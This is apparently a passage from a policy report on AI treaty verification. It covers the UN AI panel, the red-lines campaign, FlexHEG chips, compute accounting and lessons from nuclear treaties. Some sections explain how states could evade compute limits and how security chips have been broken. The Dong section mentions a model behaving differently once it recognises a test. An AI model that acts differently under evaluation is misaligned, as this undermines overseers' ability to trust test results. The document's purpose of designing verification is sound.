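Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian among them. Some members work for AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta, and others study subjects far from AI safety, such as children's rights.

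The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes the panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". In the United Nations' recording of the launch, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Ressa said that the findings were the minimum on which all 40 members agreed, and that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work.

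This is better evidence of a shared diagnosis than the IDAIS statements, because the General Assembly drew the members from many fields and regions and did not require them to share Bengio's fears. The words "on its own" also show that the agreement covers more than misuse. But someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can still agree that AI "could" cause one. The members also wrote the report in only about a month and a half.

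Like the Safety Report's experts, the panel makes no policy recommendations. Bengio told reporters that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and that recommending policies would politicise the panel's work. An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing their subject to governments without success. Bengio replied that the UN had created a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for governments to discuss policy, and that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the panel.

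His answer makes sense if the aim is a text that American and Chinese experts can both sign. It also means the panel can't tell governments whether they need a treaty. Governments were less united that summer, and Brookings titled its account of their meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 Bengio joined a more direct campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Launched during the UN General Assembly, it urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed, including Yao, Zhang, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zhipu signed as an organisation under its new name, Z.ai. Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind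 and Anthropic did not sign.

The campaign does not endorse any particular red lines. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, but governments still have to decide which red lines to adopt, the question on which they are most likely to disagree. The organisers suggest examples that go well beyond the Beijing list, including bans on mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Such bans would restrict what governments do with AI, so the United States and China might find them harder to accept than limits on self-replicating AI.

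In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than 20. They list Britain, the EU, India, Japan and several others as workshop participants, but not the American or Chinese government. They had hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would at least invite negotiations, or that a group of willing states would start them. With less than a month left, governments have not announced the binding agreement that the signatories wanted.

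### Whether officials have listened

The best-documented contact between the scientists and a government took place at a meeting in Beijing in 2024. On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* treated the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. The officials' enthusiasm at a private meeting did not commit their government to anything, though Chinese officials also met the scientists in Shanghai the next year.

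In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang says many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. He knows Chinese policymaking well, but he also co-founded IDAIS and doesn't name a regulation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is a more independent source. It credits unofficial dialogues, including the Oxford and Beijing meetings, with informing later official negotiations. The Safety Report has had a clearer but more technical use. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that researchers at a 2025 conference in Singapore built on the Safety Report when they chose priorities for safety research.

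Chinese leaders increasingly talk about the same dangers as the scientists. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples, including a call to ensure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". The similar language doesn't prove that the dialogues influenced Chinese leaders. The dialogues can't have created all of this official interest, because MIRI's examples include a governance initiative that China's foreign ministry issued in October 2023, the month IDAIS first met.

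At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke about the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford, describes this as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The commentary also questions whether he meant the same thing as Bengio. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment and power. If Xi had this in mind, China could promise to keep AI under human control without agreeing to slow down any laboratory.

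## Could compliance be checked?

In 2024 Bengio knew of no reliable way to verify an AI treaty, and he proposed checking hardware rather than software. Inspectors who read a company's code today would learn little about what the company ran last month. But training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could track these chips from the factory, and engineers could design them to report how they are used or to block forbidden uses.

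*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, also calls computing power one of the most promising things to check. Bengio sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board in 2024, so the advisers' support may not be entirely independent of his.

### How many chips a cheater needs

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A single chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would take about 8,000 years to reach that limit, so a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach it in 90 days. They would cost nearly $1 billion at $30,000 each, the price *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses for Nvidia's H100 chip. They would draw about 22 megawatts before cooling, at 700 watts each. A rival that follows chip sales and studies satellite images would have a good chance of noticing.

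Suppose that better algorithms give the same result with a tenth of the computation. About 3,200 chips would be enough, and they could fit in a fairly ordinary data centre. The run would use only 10^25 FLOP, so it would no longer break the treaty. Governments could lower the limit to match, but they would then have to monitor many more chip owners, most of them doing harmless work. A developer that still had all 32,000 chips could finish the smaller run in nine days, between two monthly inspections.

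A cheater could also spread the chips out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Seven such sites would be enough for the original 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track the chips than search for secret data centres.

Bengio conceded two weaknesses, cheaper training and stolen weights. A cheater with stolen weights could skip the training run.

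### How a FlexHEG chip would work

Bengio has promoted a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. He recommended a memo on it in his July 2024 essay and cited a longer report in his Aspen paper. That report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), describes a system that would work roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can read, encrypt or block it.
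2. During training, thousands of chips exchange partial results. Each secure processor records how much computation went into a result and sends that "receipt" along with it. Adding up the receipts, back to the untrained model, gives the total FLOP behind the finished weights.
3. The processor signs a short statement for the other country, for example that a model with a certain digital fingerprint took fewer than 10^26 FLOP. The statement doesn't reveal the training data or method.
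4. If an operation would take the total over the limit, the processor stops the chip from performing it. The processor can also encrypt the finished weights so that only approved chips can run the model.
5. Governments change the rules through software updates, which an agreed number of them must sign. A chip that misses an update, due perhaps every three months, stops working.
6. If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, the chip erases its secrets and blows thousands or millions of tiny fuses, which disable it permanently.

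Encrypting the weights would make a model much harder to steal, which partly addresses Bengio's worry about theft, but it can't help with models that companies have already released openly. The design would also prevent some violations that an inspector could only discover. The chips would not need to send data to a regulator, and the design would be open source, so anyone could examine it.

Software updates create a political problem because, if a treaty requires both countries to sign them, either can refuse and wait for the other's chips to stop. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips return permanently to a minimal rule, such as a limit on how many can work together. This would protect each country from sabotage, but also let either abandon all the stricter rules.

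The engineering is unfinished too. IBM already sells small security processors in enclosures with the highest American security rating, but AI chips give off far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a chip behind two centimetres of copper would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of its enclosure, which seems manageable. They could not tell whether a government's experts could break into the best enclosures, or how much this would cost per chip, which matters because a cheater would have to open thousands of them.

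They expected development to take several years and wanted it to start immediately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited researchers to apply for grants, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part follow-up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), from that series, sets out the technical options. Baker and colleagues group this newer version with "network taps", devices that read the traffic between chips. Engineers could fit some taps to chips already in use, which would avoid the expense of replacing them. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

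### Several imperfect checks

Baker and colleagues have worked out what Bengio's several layers of protection could mean for a treaty. A country would declare its large computing clusters and what it uses them for, and its rival would then have to establish four things:

- The declarations describe what the chips really did.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
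- The country has no hidden clusters.

A cheater will choose whichever of these is hardest to check, so a treaty is only about as strong as its weakest check.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate equipment, either network taps or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. If two independent layers each miss 30% of violations, only 9% will escape both. But a second layer adds much less if it tends to miss the same violations as the first. A network tap in a declared data centre can't reveal a secret one, so finding hidden sites would depend on chip tracking, informants and intelligence.

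The layers inside the chips are currently the least secure. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student used a laptop to break a certified Intel security chip, and that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protective technologies. They expect that cheaters could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, start from pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can easily spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They still conclude that governments could verify rules on AI development within a few years, if they make a serious effort. The estimates for particular methods vary widely:

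| Method | Time before governments could use it | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | None, if they have access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Little | Baker and colleagues |
| New verification devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| A version of FlexHEG for existing chips | Under two years to design and test, plus installation | Scher and Thiergart |
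| New functions inside AI chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Reliable checks on all rules for data-centre computing | Up to five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months is probably the least certain. Harack and colleagues themselves say the cost and difficulty of installing network devices on a large scale are still unclear.

Scher and Thiergart offer the most practical advice for governments that need to act quickly, which is to rely on more access for inspectors where technology is immature. Inspectors can count chips without new technology. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could keep fast internal links but have an outside link that is only fast enough to answer users' questions and too slow for joining a large training run. To check this limit, inspectors would need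 to see the cables but not the code.

Researchers disagree about how much verification should rely on people. Baker and colleagues think each of their layers could verify compliance alone if governments implemented it fully, although they admit it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on personnel alone. That doubt seems right for China and the United States, where an engineer who reported a secret national project to a foreign rival would risk a long prison sentence.

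The newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), has both Chinese and Western authors. The Safe AI Forum published it five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Shih, Song and colleagues distinguish checks based on oversight, on technical proof and on infrastructure. They say that these methods vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They agree that the two countries should develop a verification system in a way both can trust.

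All these timetables depend on political will, and delay makes the task harder. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After five years, a run that took 32,000 chips would take about 1,000, which is at or below the smallest scale Baker and colleagues designed their system to monitor. They accept that no treaty could keep a fixed capability out of reach forever. Verification could instead cover the newest and largest systems, giving governments time to prepare defences before others catch up.

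Some promises are also much easier to verify than others. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work. The understanding on military AI that the American government announced in November is therefore among the hardest to check.

### What earlier treaties suggest

Bengio credits verification with making past nuclear treaties possible. Harack and colleagues give the example of new ways to verify missiles, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. But better technology doesn't settle how much checking is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections could help when seismologists couldn't tell an underground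 explosion from an earthquake, but they also gave spies an opportunity. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a scientific conclusion.

The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty could similarly limit large commercial training runs but not military projects. That would still reduce some risks, but each government would continue to fear what the other was building in secret.

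*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes, more optimistically, that with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a partial verification system they could expand quickly once they had the political will. This supports Bengio's view that the work should begin before a treaty exists.

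Bengio also mentions the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, would have given them up after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first, and the plan failed. A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. The leading country will want proof that inspections work before it gives anything up, and the country behind will suspect that it is opening its laboratories while its rival keeps the lead.

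The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. Some former Soviet biologists reportedly said they had believed the Americans were cheating too, because they saw no other point in a treaty without checks. The lack of verification may therefore have encouraged the cheating as well as hidden it.

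Biology would have been difficult to check in any case. Daley points out that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons, whereas a missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. AI falls in between, because a cluster of 32,000 chips is as conspicuous as a factory but can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

### Would either government let inspectors in?

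The British foreign-policy institute Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are politically impossible for now. It argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home. Chatham House expects serious governance to emerge only after a crisis.

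This objection is strongest against a treaty that lets foreign inspectors examine the weights. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has described cryptographic methods that could make this access unnecessary. One country runs an agreed test on its private data, and the other sees only the result and proof that the right test ran on the right data.

Harack and colleagues explain how compliance with an AI agreement might be checked. Equipment in a Chinese data centre would produce coded fingerprints of all the data its chips handled. The Chinese developer would later bring the data to a neutral data centre built and guarded by both countries. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, run the American tests, and release only the results. American developers would go through the same process with Chinese tests.

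The two countries would still have to trust the equipment. Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese inspectors could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden functions. They suggest making the verification devices from older, simpler chips, which the two countries could produce together.

Daley's deeper worry is that even a series of simple "pass" results could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, which a rival could combine with satellite images, hiring records and power data. Countries would also have to consider what future AI might extract from records they hand over today. They may therefore share less, and politicians who oppose the agreement could use the resulting doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Daley recommends testing the methods jointly before negotiating positions harden,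 and measuring how much information the methods leak as well as how much cheating they catch.

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that the two countries don't need to trust each other before they cooperate, just as Cold War arms control didn't wait for trust. Dong wants outside parties to test models before release, and developers to keep tamper-evident records of what their models do afterwards. Cryptography would protect the models' weights. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries would design the checks together, because Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests.

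Dong's proposal avoids the kind of access that Chatham House thinks China cannot accept, because outsiders would check the models without seeing the weights. But Dong doesn't speak for the Chinese government and mostly discusses tests of finished models rather than limits on training. Dong also acknowledges that a model may behave differently during such tests if it recognises that someone is testing it.

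The United States may be at least as reluctant as China to accept monitoring. Its companies have the leading models, so they have more secrets to lose, and monitors could learn which data centres support national-security work and how quickly the country could mobilise its chips. In 1963 the United States wanted more inspections than Khrushchev would offer, but it might now offer fewer than China wants.

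Verification could also benefit the United States. Baker and colleagues suggest that if American officials could check how foreign buyers use advanced chips, they might replace some export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. China would get better chips in return for accepting the checks. Some people in the industry also want verification tools. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support technology for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Chatham House had expected companies to resist costly verification, and their executives may still resist when inspectors ask for access.

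Daley's test case is an agreement under which each government would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no limit on what either could build. Each would get warning of what its rival was doing and some practice at checking. Both governments might find this easier to accept, but it is much less than Bengio wants. Even this agreement might fail if one government expected a decisive lead, since that government would gain more from surprise than from warning.
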